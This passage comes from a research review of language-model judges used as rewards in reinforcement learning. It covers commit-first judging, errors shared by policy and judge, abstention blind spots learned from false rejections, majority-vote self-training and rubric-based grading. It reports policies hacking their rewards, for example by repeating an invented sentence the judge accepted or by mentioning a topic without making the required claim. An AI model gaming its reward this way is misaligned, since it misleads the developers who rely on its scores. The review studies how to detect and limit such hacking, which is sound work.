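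The more serious difficulty is that few of the policy's mistakes came from false beliefs that the judge could share. Policy and judge were the same model, but the policy answered without thinking, and most of its errors were slips that the model could avoid when it worked through the problem. The experiment shows that seeing an answer can mislead a judge that could have solved the problem itself, but it can't show how often a judge would get the problem wrong even without seeing an answer.

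### The limit on what answering first can do

A judge that fixes its answer independently and accepts only exact matches can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. This gives the bound

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − judge's own accuracy

where the accuracy is measured on the questions the policy got wrong. Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems, which puts the limit at 7%. Its actual rate was 1.2% because its mistakes were usually different from the policy's. The judge told to solve the problem before scoring was at 71.9%, ten times the limit, so its "own" solutions can't have been independent of the answer it was shown.

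The bound is an average, so it can obscure the questions that matter most. Suppose a policy gives 100 wrong answers, of which 90 are arithmetic slips and 10 come from a misconception that the judge shares. An example of such a misconception is that a straight 100-metre fence with a post every 10 metres needs 10 posts, when it needs 11.

| | Judge that scores the visible answer | Judge that answers first |
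|---|---|---|
| Slips accepted | 65 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Fence answers accepted | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| False-positive rate | 72% | 10% |

The judge that answers first is right on 90 of the 100 questions, so the bound is 10%, and the judge reaches it. On the fence questions, its accuracy is zero and the bound is 100%, which gives no protection. It also rejects every output that correctly gives 11 posts. Training with this judge would remove the slips but reinforce the misconception, even though the overall false-positive rate would look excellent.

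Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, observed something close to this. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs for four small tasks in 12 rounds of eight programs, and the two best-scoring programs from each round seeded the next. Half the score came from visible tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Gozel counted the programs that scored at least 0.8 but failed a hidden set of tests. On two tasks, Sonnet wrote correct code from the start. The table shows the counts for the other two, out of 96 programs in each of two runs.

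| Task | Judge scores the program | Judge solves the task first |
|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Parsing durations | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

On the second task, the judge's own solution was wrong because it accepted malformed input. In one run, the final programs scored 0.99 but passed two thirds of the hidden tests, exactly the same share as the judge's solution.

The first task fits Zhou's explanation less well than the table suggests. The faulty programs merged the intervals (1, 2) and (3, 4), which don't touch, and the judge quoted the line responsible as a reason for full marks. When Gozel had the judge solve the task alone, it succeeded in only one of three attempts and made versions of the same mistake in the other two. So the judge accepted the faulty programs partly because it was prone to the same mistake. Answering first worked because the solution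 the judge committed to was correct, which may have been luck given its success rate. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company, solved the task every time. With Haiku as an ordinary judge, only 4 of the 96 programs scored at least 0.8 while failing the hidden tests.

Gozel recommends measuring how often a judge can solve the tasks before relying on this defence. The measurement cost pennies here but requires some ground truth. Gozel's evidence covers four tasks, and Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators. Lin and colleagues tested more models, and their results support the recommendation. On MMLU-Pro, using a judge's own answer as the reference improved its verdicts only if the judge got more than about half of the questions right.

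Few developers seem to use the method. Gozel examined the default judge prompts in eight popular evaluation frameworks, and none of the 24 relevant prompts made the judge commit to its own answer before seeing the one it was judging. Nine told the judge to work through the problem while it could see that answer. In Zhou's study, the judge still had a false-positive rate of 71.9% with this kind of prompt.

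### The Gemma and code experiments

Zhou repeated the training loop with Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge. In three of five runs, the pass rate rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, while accuracy stayed near 24%. In the other two, neither the pass rate nor the false-positive rate rose. All five runs used the same models and procedure, so whether training exploits the judge's weakness within two rounds depends partly on chance. A single run in which neither rate rises is therefore poor evidence that a judge is safe.

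When Qwen3-4B solved each problem first and supplied the reward instead, it accepted about 0.5% of wrong answers in all three runs Zhou tried. Accuracy did not improve in these runs or when the Qwen policy trained on such a reward. The answer key had raised accuracy by only three points in the Qwen loop, so the lack of improvement is weak evidence about the judge. Still, Zhou has shown only that the policy did not hack this reward, and not yet that the policy can learn much from it.

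The code experiment used 120 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, with hidden unit tests as ground truth, and did not suppress reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B solved 30% of the problems and accepted 44.5% of its own wrong programs. A panel of this model, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B unanimously accepted 16% of the wrong programs, compared with the 7% expected if their errors were independent. Correlation therefore increased unanimous acceptance of wrong answers by a larger proportion than on the maths problems, where the individual judges already accepted so many wrong answers that correlation could add little.

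Zhou then had judges choose among 16 programs for each problem. With the 1.7B model as judge, the gap between the acceptance rate and the true rate of correctness grew from 20 points for one program to 59 for the best of 16, while the share of chosen programs that were correct rose only from 27% to 29%. Writing its own solution first reduced the 8B judge's gap from 38 points to 23, and the 14B judge did no better than that. The 1.7B judge's own solutions were mostly wrong, and writing them first raised its gap from 59 points to 64. Prompt wording also had a large effect. On the same programs, a Llama judge rejected too many under a strict instruction and accepted too many under a lenient one, with a gap of 72 points.

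### Verification across model families

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, make a stronger case for common training. They studied 37 open models on nine benchmarks, and measured how much a judge helps by

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

If a policy is right 60% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, 82% of accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 points over the policy's own accuracy. Gains were largest when a judge assessed models from other families and smallest when it assessed its own answers. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers the judge accepted. More capable models accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families.

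All these judges saw the answers they judged, so visibility can't explain the differences between model families. Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models gain little from judging their own answers because they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and in 1% to 2% of Llama 3's. The errors that remain after this checking are presumably the ones the model can't detect. If so, shared beliefs matter more for a policy that reasons than for Zhou's policy, which had no chance to check its work.

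However, nobody had optimised those answers against a judge. When Zhou trained the Qwen policy against a Llama judge, the final gap was 0.40, compared with 0.61 when the policy judged itself, so using a judge from another model family narrowed the gap but did not close it. The strength of the model that wrote the answer also matters. On difficult open-ended mathematics, *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that GPT-5 was worse at spotting errors in Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions than in its own.

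### Each cause without the other

Judges can share errors even when they see no candidate answer. Kohli's nine judges only labelled pairs of sentences, yet all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items.

Training on majority votes is a more extreme case. The policy answers a question several times, and each output that matches the most common answer earns a reward, without a judge. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), this reward eventually rose sharply while accuracy on held-out questions collapsed, because the policy had learned to give nearly the same final answer to every question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example in which every output ended with the answer 0, including one whose reasoning had already reached the correct answer of 68.4 grams.

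This starts, according to *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), when a wrong answer that is slightly more common than the right one becomes the label. Training then makes it more common still, until the right answer disappears. Wrong majorities were much more frequent on hard questions. Majority voting can also work well, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) traces the difference to whether the errors share a component across a batch of questions. A judge that answers first should therefore get its answers from a model that training doesn't change, or they will drift along with the policy's answers.

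*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports the reverse case, in which a judge that saw the answer without first committing to its own still worked as a reward. The judge, built on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, was used to train Qwen3-1.7B. It read each solution without a reference answer and output the probability that the final answer was correct, without writing any reasoning. After 100 steps of GRPO, accuracy on new maths problems had risen from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when the answer key was used for training. The average reward stayed four to six points below true accuracy throughout training.

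In a separate 50-step run on hard problems, only 17% of the policy's answers were right, so by Zhou's formula the average reward could have been up to 83 points too high. It was 11 points too high, and the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted stayed at 9% to 10%. This contradicts Zhou's claim that a policy can hack any such reward wherever it has room to err. However, the judge was about 15 times the policy's size, the runs were short, each result comes from one seed, and the researchers work for the company that makes the judge. Still, the judge and policy came from the same model family and the answer was visible, and neither was enough to cause hacking in these runs.

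### Tasks without a single correct answer

Zhou's bound requires answers that a script can match exactly. Two correct programs can look entirely different, so on the code problems the judge still had to compare its solution with the candidate. This may be why a gap of 23 points remained.

On open-ended tasks, writing its own answer first could make a judge's assessments worse. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, varied what they showed judges. A correct reference answer helped on questions with one right answer. On news summaries, the source article made the judge's complaints more precise, but adding a correct reference summary beside it removed 82% of that improvement. A good summary can differ from the reference in many ways, and the judge apparently treated some of those differences as errors. A summary the judge wrote beforehand would probably have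 a similar effect. Zhou suggests that the judge could commit to a rubric or a set of executable tests before it reads the answer, but has not tried either.

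## What a policy learns from its judge's blind spots

Most of the experiments so far concern wrong answers that a judge accepts. Judges also reject right answers, and a policy can learn from those mistakes. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". In one case, a judge rejected eleven right answers about the capitals of former states. On questions not seen in training, the policy then refused to name nearly all such capitals.

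### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

Yue and Vance compared the answer key, five open judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters, the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, a judge that saw the reference answer, and artificial graders with planted errors over 814 runs. In each run, they trained one policy, either Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen2.5 7B, with GRPO for 120 steps on 750 questions from one of three public question sets, then tested it on about 750 others.

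An answer scores 1 if the grader accepts it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" scores 0.5, so answering has the higher expected reward only if the grader is more likely than not to accept. Suppose the policy answers "Rome" seven times out of eight and says "I don't know" once. The refusal has an advantage of about −2.6 if the grader accepts "Rome" and about +2.6 if the grader rejects it, in which case GRPO makes refusing more likely.

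The open judges were too lenient at their default setting to teach this. The Qwen judge accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained policies' answers, many of them wrong, and its policies learned to answer everything. One of the three question sets was PopQA, limited in these runs to questions about its most popular subjects. Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions from this set, compared with 11 after training with the answer key. Yue and Vance therefore made the judges stricter. Each judge outputs a probability that an answer is right, and they raised the threshold for acceptance until the judge accepted only 50% or 35% of the untrained policy's answers. They also tried a milder, key-matched threshold, at which the judge accepts as many answers as the answer key does.

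A judge that accepts fewer answers than are right must reject some right ones, even if it never accepts a wrong one. If a share r of the answers is right and the judge accepts a share a, it rejects at least 1 − a ÷ r of the right ones. About 83% of Llama's PopQA answers were right, so a judge that accepts 35% of them rejects at least 58% of the right ones. Judges differ in which right answers they reject.

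Raising the reward for "I don't know" from 0.5 to 0.85, which might seem a simpler remedy, leaves the advantage at −2.6 in the example above. Yue and Vance tried the higher reward in a few runs without dividing by the standard deviation. In those runs, the policies lost no more former capitals with the judges than with the answer key at the same rate of abstention. But the Qwen judge still rewarded wrong answers, and the Qwen policy gave twice as many of them as it did with the answer key.

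### The capitals of former states

Seventeen of the 750 PopQA training questions asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered twelve correctly before training, but the Qwen judge at its strictest threshold rejected eleven of those answers. It gave "Rome" a 96% probability of being the capital of the Roman Republic, below the 98% threshold. The judge's lack of knowledge explains only some such rejections. On another question set, it could answer 67% to 81% of the questions on which it rejected a right answer.

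Yue and Vance then asked Llama for the capitals of 270 other former states and 65 present-day ones. Before training, it had named 187 of the former capitals and all 65 of the present-day ones correctly. After training, it said "I don't know" to 98% of those 187 questions, including the ones about the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia, but to only 1% of the questions about present-day states. When Yue and Vance blocked the tokens that begin a refusal, it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused, so it had not lost most of the answers.

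To test whether the twelve training answers caused this, they built graders that copied a judge's rejections on the training questions. They then set the verdicts on those twelve answers by hand and left the rest unchanged. The table covers the unseen former capitals that the policy had known and shows the share it refused.

| Former capitals rejected in training, of 12 | Llama, strict grader | Qwen, strict grader | Llama, key-matched grader |
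|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% | 5% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% | not tested |
| 8 | 91% | 81% | not tested |
| 12 | 97% | 76% | 90% |

Four rejections among 750 questions were enough to make Llama refuse most questions in the category. The key-matched column is the most convincing because Llama abstained on only 6% to 8% of all new questions there. Each figure comes from only two or three runs, but in all three columns, every run with twelve rejections had more refusals than every run with no rejections.

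Strictness alone accounts for part of the loss under the strict grader, since Llama refused 31% of former capitals even when the grader accepted all twelve. But the effect also depends on which kinds of question the grader rejects. Another grader rejected whole kinds of question, but not the capitals. The policies trained with it abstained on about two thirds or more of all new questions, yet refused at most 2% of the former capitals.

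The policy's refusal rates were also more extreme than the judge's rejection rates. The strict OLMo judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former capitals and 46% of those about present-day capitals. The Llama policy it trained refused 89% of questions about former capitals but only 5% of those about present-day ones. The reward may explain this. If a policy can't predict which answers to a kind of question the judge will accept, it gets the most reward by refusing all questions of that kind when the judge accepts less than half of the answers, and by answering them all otherwise. This can't be the full explanation, because a rule based on expected reward failed to predict the differences between judges.

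### Single answers and kinds of question

When a judge rewards a wrong answer to a training question, the error mostly doesn't spread to new questions. On training questions, judges accepted their own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, because the policy had memorised answers that its judge rewarded. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points. Yue and Vance divide the effect on new questions by the effect on training questions to measure how far an error spreads.

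| Error in the grader's verdicts | Effect on new questions ÷ effect on training questions |
|---|---|
| Accepts an arbitrary but fixed set of wrong answers | 0.01 |
| Rejects right answers on a random half of the questions of every kind | 0.04 |
| Accepts wrong answers that other judges tend to reject | 0.09 |
| Rejects right answers as a strict judge does | 0.17–0.27 |
| Accepts wrong answers that all the judges accept | 0.26 |
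| Accepts long wrong answers | 0.67 |
| Rejects right answers on eight kinds of question | 0.77–0.87 |

A grader's error spreads if the policy can recognise the pattern in a new question or in its own answer, so both false rejections and false acceptances can spread. Training with a grader that accepted long wrong answers made the policy's answers to new questions longer in all eight runs. A direct test found no clear difference between how far false rejections and false acceptances spread.

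*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* offers a mechanism, from experiments on maths problems. GRPO adds up the updates from all the questions in a batch and applies the sum to one set of parameters. For B updates of equal length s, with an average cosine of ρ between pairs of them,

length of the sum = s × √(B × (1 + (B − 1) × ρ))

Twelve updates with nothing in common (ρ = 0) add up to about 3.5 times the length of one, while twelve in the same direction (ρ = 1) add up to 12 times its length. Random errors therefore mostly cancel in a large batch, but errors with a common pattern accumulate.

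The paper tested this by corrupting the answer key's verdicts for a small Qwen model and comparing the resulting expected update with the correct one. Flipping 20% of the verdicts at random did not change the update's direction. Flipping 20% by length, rejecting the longest right answers and accepting the shortest wrong ones, reduced the cosine similarity between the two updates to 0.29. When 31% were flipped by length, the cosine was negative, meaning the update pointed away from the correct one.

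A question's own update also accounted for less than 1% of the change in the policy's output on that question. This fits the memorisation in Yue and Vance's runs, where the policy saw each question about five times. The policy memorised rewarded wrong answers when questions were repeated, and extra training steps without repetition added little memorisation. The blind spots, however, were about as strong when the policy saw 3,840 different questions once each.

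Correct verdicts hardly carry over to new questions either. Yue and Vance compared each trained policy with a simple rule applied to the untrained model. The rule samples 32 answers to each question and abstains on the questions where they agree least, matching the trained policy's overall abstention rate. On a scale where answering everything correctly earns 100, policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this rule. Policies trained with Sonnet as judge scored 0.3 points above it, and those trained with the judge that had the reference scored 1.0 above, but neither difference is distinguishable from zero. Training with these graders corrected only about one answer in a hundred on new questions, because a reward can only select among answers the policy already gives, and the policy has no grader to rely on when it answers a new question.

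*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) supports part of this. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, training models to abstain was little better than using a good confidence measure to separate right answers from wrong ones. The trained models still made fewer errors, mainly because their answers had improved. Answers improved much less in Yue and Vance's runs.

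Those runs also used a penalty that kept the policy close to the untrained model. Without it, between 22% and 94% of the answers to new questions changed. One policy replied to 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which its judge accepted. Liu and colleagues' policies, also trained without such a penalty, similarly learned to cite invented rules. A rewarded wrong answer may therefore spread much further when training lets the policy drift.

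### Why false rejections usually do less harm

Research on reward hacking concentrates on false acceptances, and direct comparisons have mostly found that false rejections do less harm. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic with planted errors in the checker. When the checker rejected right answers in a common format, the models switched to another format and reached similar accuracy later. When it rejected every right answer in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. But when the checker accepted any output containing the word "python", accuracy fell to near zero. Gupta and Joshi also report that false acceptances do more harm than false rejections at the same value of J.

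The arithmetic models could avoid the rejections and still give the right answer. A policy that answers "Rome" is less able to do this, because the judge's probability depends more on the question than on which right answer it is given. The effect of the rejections also depends on the reward for refusing. If the only rewards are 0 and 1, the policy learns nothing from a question on which the grader rejects every output, so Egashira and colleagues expect a checker that rejects a whole domain to stall learning there rather than reverse it. But if "I don't know" earns 0.5, the same rejections train the policy to refuse.

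Answer keys can cause this damage as well. On NQ-open, a set of questions that people typed into Google, the key compares answers with short reference strings and rejected 37% to 39% of the correct ones. These rejections were spread across all kinds of question, and the policies learned to refuse in general. Llama abstained on 70% of new questions and ended with slightly less reward than the untrained model. In four of six runs, Qwen said "I don't know" to everything. Even when Yue and Vance blocked refusals, those four policies got only 4% of new questions right, compared with 26% for the untrained model.

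### Why averages and panels miss the loss

A developer would probably watch accuracy and the abstention rate. To test whether these measures reveal a blind spot, Yue and Vance trained comparison policies with an answer key that rejected right answers at random, then compared them with judge-trained policies that had equal abstention rates. Per 100 new questions, the policies trained with the strictest judges refused 25.5 whose answers they knew, and the comparison policies refused 26.6. The judges changed which questions the policies refused, but not how many. Policies refused more often than the comparison policies on the kinds of question where their judge accepted answers least often, and less often on some of the kinds where it accepted more.

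The loss also has little effect on the average because the category is small. Llama could correctly answer 11 questions about former capitals among the 750 PopQA test questions. Refusing all 11 loses half a point on each, which lowers the average by 0.7 points on the 100-point scale. When Yue and Vance changed the twelve verdicts under the key-matched grader, the reward fell by 2.6 points, less than the 3.4-point spread among runs in which the grader accepted all twelve.

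At the key-matched threshold with the Qwen and Mistral judges, Llama kept nearly all its reward and gave a third as many wrong answers as at the default threshold. Despite these good averages, it refused questions about 42% and 38% of the former capitals it knew, compared with 4% to 5% when rejections were random. With the Gemma and OLMo judges, it refused only 3% and 7%. The refusal rate in single runs with the Qwen judge ranged from 10% to 68%, so a low rate in one run is little evidence that the next will also be low.

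Gupta and Joshi describe a similar case in which policies were trained on self-generated rewards. Across three models, the policies lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gained the ability to solve only 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed flat or rose. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting results by problem and by category.

A panel of judges doesn't prevent the loss if its members reject the same answers. On PopQA, when one of four strict judges from different companies rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases. A majority vote of five judges, set to accept 35% of answers, rejected ten or eleven of the twelve former capitals in training. The policies trained with this panel refused 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the unseen ones. The panel classified right and wrong answers better than any of its members did, but this didn't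 help because most of the judges rejected the same former capitals.

Kohli found a similar concentration of errors in his panel of nine judges. Wrongly calling two sentences contradictory made up 51% of the errors that all nine shared, although only 16.5% of the items were contradictions.

A panel might still help indirectly. It separates right from wrong answers better than a single judge does, so a developer can make it less strict without accepting more wrong answers. At such a setting, Yue and Vance's panel rejected two of the twelve training answers for one policy and four for the other, while single judges rejected four to eight. Yue and Vance did not train a policy with the panel, and the improvement could be small, because four rejections were enough to remove most of the category for Llama under the strict grader.

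### A policy graded by its own earlier answers

If a policy learns its judge's uncertainty but little of its knowledge, a grader without outside knowledge might work as well. Yue and Vance drew 32 answers to each training question from the model before training. If at least 20 agreed, that answer became the key for the question. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. This required generating 24,000 short answers, while a judge has to score up to 30,720 answers in a single run.

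Across the six combinations of policy and question set, the policies' true reward on new questions was 0.2 points below that of policies trained with the answer key, with a 95% interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above. They refused to answer about only 9% (Qwen) and 11% (Llama) of the former capitals they had known. None of the 18 runs produced a policy that refused every question.

This is surprising because the grader shares every error that the policy makes consistently. If the untrained model gives the wrong answer of 10 posts for the earlier fence example in 30 of 32 samples, the vote rewards that answer. The result is possible because the task is to learn when to abstain. The vote teaches the policy to refuse where its answers vary, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers, and it contains no separate judgment about former states that the policy could learn. Training with the answer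 key could in principle do better by teaching the policy to drop its consistent errors. Policies trained with the key did drop more of these errors, but they also dropped more of the untrained model's consistent right answers, which were six times as numerous as its consistent errors.

The method failed for Qwen on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, where the reward was 3.4 points below the answer key's. The untrained model often repeated the same wrong answer across samples. Its answers were right half the time only when about 29 of 32 samples agreed, while in the other five combinations 8 to 23 were enough. With a cut-off of 20, the vote rewarded many answers that were more likely wrong than right, and the policy answered nearly everything. Raising the cut-off to 27 restored the reward. Finding the right cut-off requires labelled questions, and 100 are too few to find it precisely. For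 this combination, estimates from 100 questions placed the point where half the answers are right anywhere from 15 to 31.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways a vote can go wrong. The model's most common answer may be wrong, or the vote may miss that answer because there are too few samples. Drawing more samples fixes only the second problem, and Qwen's trouble on TriviaQA came from its most common answers. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) similarly find that many self-generated rewards strengthen the model's existing preferences. This helps if the model's confidence matches its correctness and fails badly if not.

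It probably also matters that the votes came from the untrained model and stayed fixed. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, training collapsed when the votes came from the changing policy, but fixed votes kept it stable on maths problems, with comparable accuracy. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* gives some evidence against fixed votes, because they delivered much less of the answer key's update than fresh votes did, despite being nearly as accurate. This may matter less for a policy that is learning only when to answer.

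Policies trained with better graders still scored higher than those trained on their own votes, by 2.0 points with Sonnet as the judge and by 3.1 points with the judge that had the reference. Both graders also preserved the former capitals. The self-agreement result therefore counts mainly against reference-free judges of about the policy's size, and only when they are used to teach abstention. It doesn't show that a policy can correct its own misconceptions.

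### Checking a judge by kind of question

Yue and Vance recommend a check before training. The developer takes answers that the model already gives almost every time, has the judge score them, and counts the rejections for each kind of question. If the judge rejects most answers to one kind of question, the policy will probably stop giving them. About nine in ten of these answers were right on PopQA, so the developer doesn't need labels for this check. After training, the developer also breaks refusals down by kind of question.

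They tested this on questions of the form "In what country is X?", which the judges had often rejected in training. On 2,569 new PopQA questions, mostly about much less popular subjects, they looked at the country questions that Llama had answered correctly almost every time before training. Policies trained with the strictest judges refused 83% of these, compared with 42% for policies trained with random rejections and 3% for policies trained with the answer key. But at the key-matched threshold, training with the judges did no more damage than training with random rejections.

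The count was also less informative at that threshold. Across ten kinds of question, its rank correlation with Llama's later refusals was 0.65 at the strictest threshold, 0.50 at the middle one and 0.14 at the key-matched one. This matters because a developer who wants to keep the reward high would choose the key-matched threshold.

The developer also has to divide the questions into the right kinds. Capital questions had the lowest rejection count of the ten kinds because most of them asked about familiar countries, and this low count hid the rejected answers about former states. Yue and Vance built their test of former capitals only after noticing those rejections in the training data. Even that category was too narrow, because policies trained with the strictest Qwen judge also refused many questions about the capitals of little-known present-day places. A developer could look for a common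 subject in the rejected answers, but may not see the pattern the policy has learned.

All of this evidence comes from short factual answers and models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the blind spots were weaker in smaller policies. Yue and Vance also looked for a blind spot in judges of open-ended writing. Two untrained models answered or refused 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful requests in ten categories, and two judges scored the responses. The judges' rejections of harmless responses did not concentrate in any category, so Yue and Vance had no blind spot to test and trained no policy. Whether a policy would likewise learn a judge's tendency to reject responses to one kind of request is still untested.

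## Whether scoring against a rubric makes the reward easier to validate

When an expert gives a medical reply 6 out of 10 and a judge gives it 8, a developer can't easily tell why they disagree. The judge may have missed a factual error or scored the reply higher for its tone. A rubric replaces the overall score with narrower questions, such as whether the reply warns about a drug's side effects. An expert can answer each question separately, so the developer can see which criteria the judge gets wrong and how often.

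Scoring against a rubric makes the judge's errors easier to locate, but the developer also has to validate the rubric. A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward bad answers if the rubric leaves out something important.

### From verdicts to a reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) compares the usual weighted sum of a rubric judge's verdicts with a single overall score from a judge that reads the whole rubric. Only the weighted sum lets a developer trace the reward to individual verdicts. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a version of the sum that also covers things an answer should avoid:

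reward = (weights of desirable criteria met + weights of undesirable criteria avoided) ÷ sum of all weights

Suppose a parent asks how to treat a child's fever. The rubric gives 5 points for a safe dose of a suitable drug, 3 for saying when to see a doctor and 2 for not recommending aspirin, which can cause a rare but serious illness in children. A reply that gives a safe dose of a suitable drug but doesn't mention doctors or aspirin earns 7 of 10 points, or a reward of 0.7. If the judge wrongly gives the reply the 3 points for saying when to see a doctor, the reward is 1.0. Comparing the judge's marks on each criterion with an expert's would show that the extra 0.3 came from that criterion.

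The example also contains a rubric error. A reply that recommends aspirin but meets the other two criteria earns 0.8, more than the safe reply. An expert who checked every verdict would not catch this error, because each verdict is correct. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a weighted sum lets an answer make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones.

### Training with a weak and a strong judge

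Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy with GRPO on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. They compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini (a cheap, older OpenAI model), with a strong one, gpt-oss-120b, which Liu and colleagues had used as their gold standard. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the same answers on the same rubrics but never supplied the reward.

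Before training, the researchers compared each judge with the panel's majority verdict on the untrained policy's answers to 1,000 questions from each field. The weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria, and the strong judge agreed on 92% in both fields. These figures make the weak judge look more reliable than it was. The panel found that the untrained policy met only about 29% of the medical criteria by weight, so a judge that marked every criterion as unmet would have agreed on roughly 71%.

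During training, they checked the judge every 25 steps on 300 test questions from each field. They looked only at newly credited criteria, which the judge marked as met at this checkpoint but not at the previous one:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

If the new credits are worth 20 points and the whole panel rejects 8 points' worth, the rate is 40%.

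| Judge and field | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 83% | Rises from 39% to 65% |
| Weak, science | 76% | Rises from 63% to 75% |
| Strong, medicine | 92% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Strong, science | 92% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

A rising rate doesn't by itself prove that the policy is exploiting the judge more. Suppose the judge wrongly credits 8 points at each checkpoint because the answers vary. The rate then rises from 40% to 67% if the points added by real improvements fall from 12 to 4. But random variation would remove credits about as often as it added them, so it can't explain why the weak judge's total score kept rising. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36, while the judge's score rose until at or near the end of training.

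Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates with the weak medical judge also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, using GPT-4.1 as the grader. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that score. Agreement before training identified the better judge here, as AUC generally did in Wang's experiment, but the two judges differed greatly in quality and each run used a single seed.

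### Similar errors in both judges

GPT-5.4 described the reason for each of the 53,447 wrong credits in the four runs, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three kinds. In 36%, the answer met only part of the criterion, for example by naming fever as a warning sign when the criterion also required a stiff neck. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer only implied, for example by treating "ask your doctor first" as a statement that a drug is unsafe in pregnancy. In the remaining 29%, the judge accepted a related claim or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim required.

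The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but both made them in nearly the same proportions, which hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that the errors come from the difficulty of checking text against rubrics rather than from one model's blind spots. If so, a policy that learns to mention a topic without making the required claim could exploit many different judges, and using a judge from another model family might make this rarer without preventing it.

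The evidence for this is limited. Both judges come from OpenAI, and two judges can make the same kinds of error in the same proportions but on different answers. The count also includes only credits that the whole panel rejected, so it leaves out any error that even one panel member shares with the judge.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tests more directly whether separate criteria remove shared bias. Twelve models judged answers, including their own, on criteria that a program can check, such as whether code passes a given test. The paper compares each judge's false-positive rate on its own answers with its rate on answers from unrelated models. On code, eight of the twelve judges had a clearly higher rate on their own answers. GPT-5 gave the right verdict 97% of the time, but it was 20 times as likely to mark a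 failed test as passed when the code was its own as when an unrelated model wrote it.

A strong model's mistakes may simply be harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared only problems of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and to zero in the easiest. On simple formatting instructions, only two of the twelve judges had a clear bias. Rubrics produced less self-preference than pairwise comparison, but about as much as an overall score. Self-preference was slightly worse when judges scored one criterion at a time than when they scored all of them together. A panel of judges from five model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

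Medical judges show a similar pattern. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked their own answers higher than outside judges did, and removing the rubric did not weaken the effect. A rubric therefore makes this bias easier to measure but does not reliably reduce it.

### How closely the panel matches experts

The panel consists of language models, so Mahmoud and colleagues compared its judgments with those of medical and science experts, who had labelled about 3,200 criteria in each field as met or not met. The table gives each grader's macro-F1 against these labels.

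| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak judge) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b (strong judge) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Panel, counting a criterion as unmet only if all three reject it | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The panel members' scores are in the range that other studies report for agreement between human experts. But the strong judge matches the experts about as well as the panel does. When the two disagree, the panel may often be wrong, so some of the strong judge's apparent errors may not be errors. The comparison gives much stronger support for using the panel to check the weak judge.

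The panel members also agreed with each other on 95% to 97% of criteria in the training data. They probably disagree with experts on many of the same criteria, though some of these disagreements could come from mistakes in the expert labels. The experts labelled answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo to other questions, so nobody has checked the panel against experts on the trained policies' answers. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the panel and the judges may share errors.

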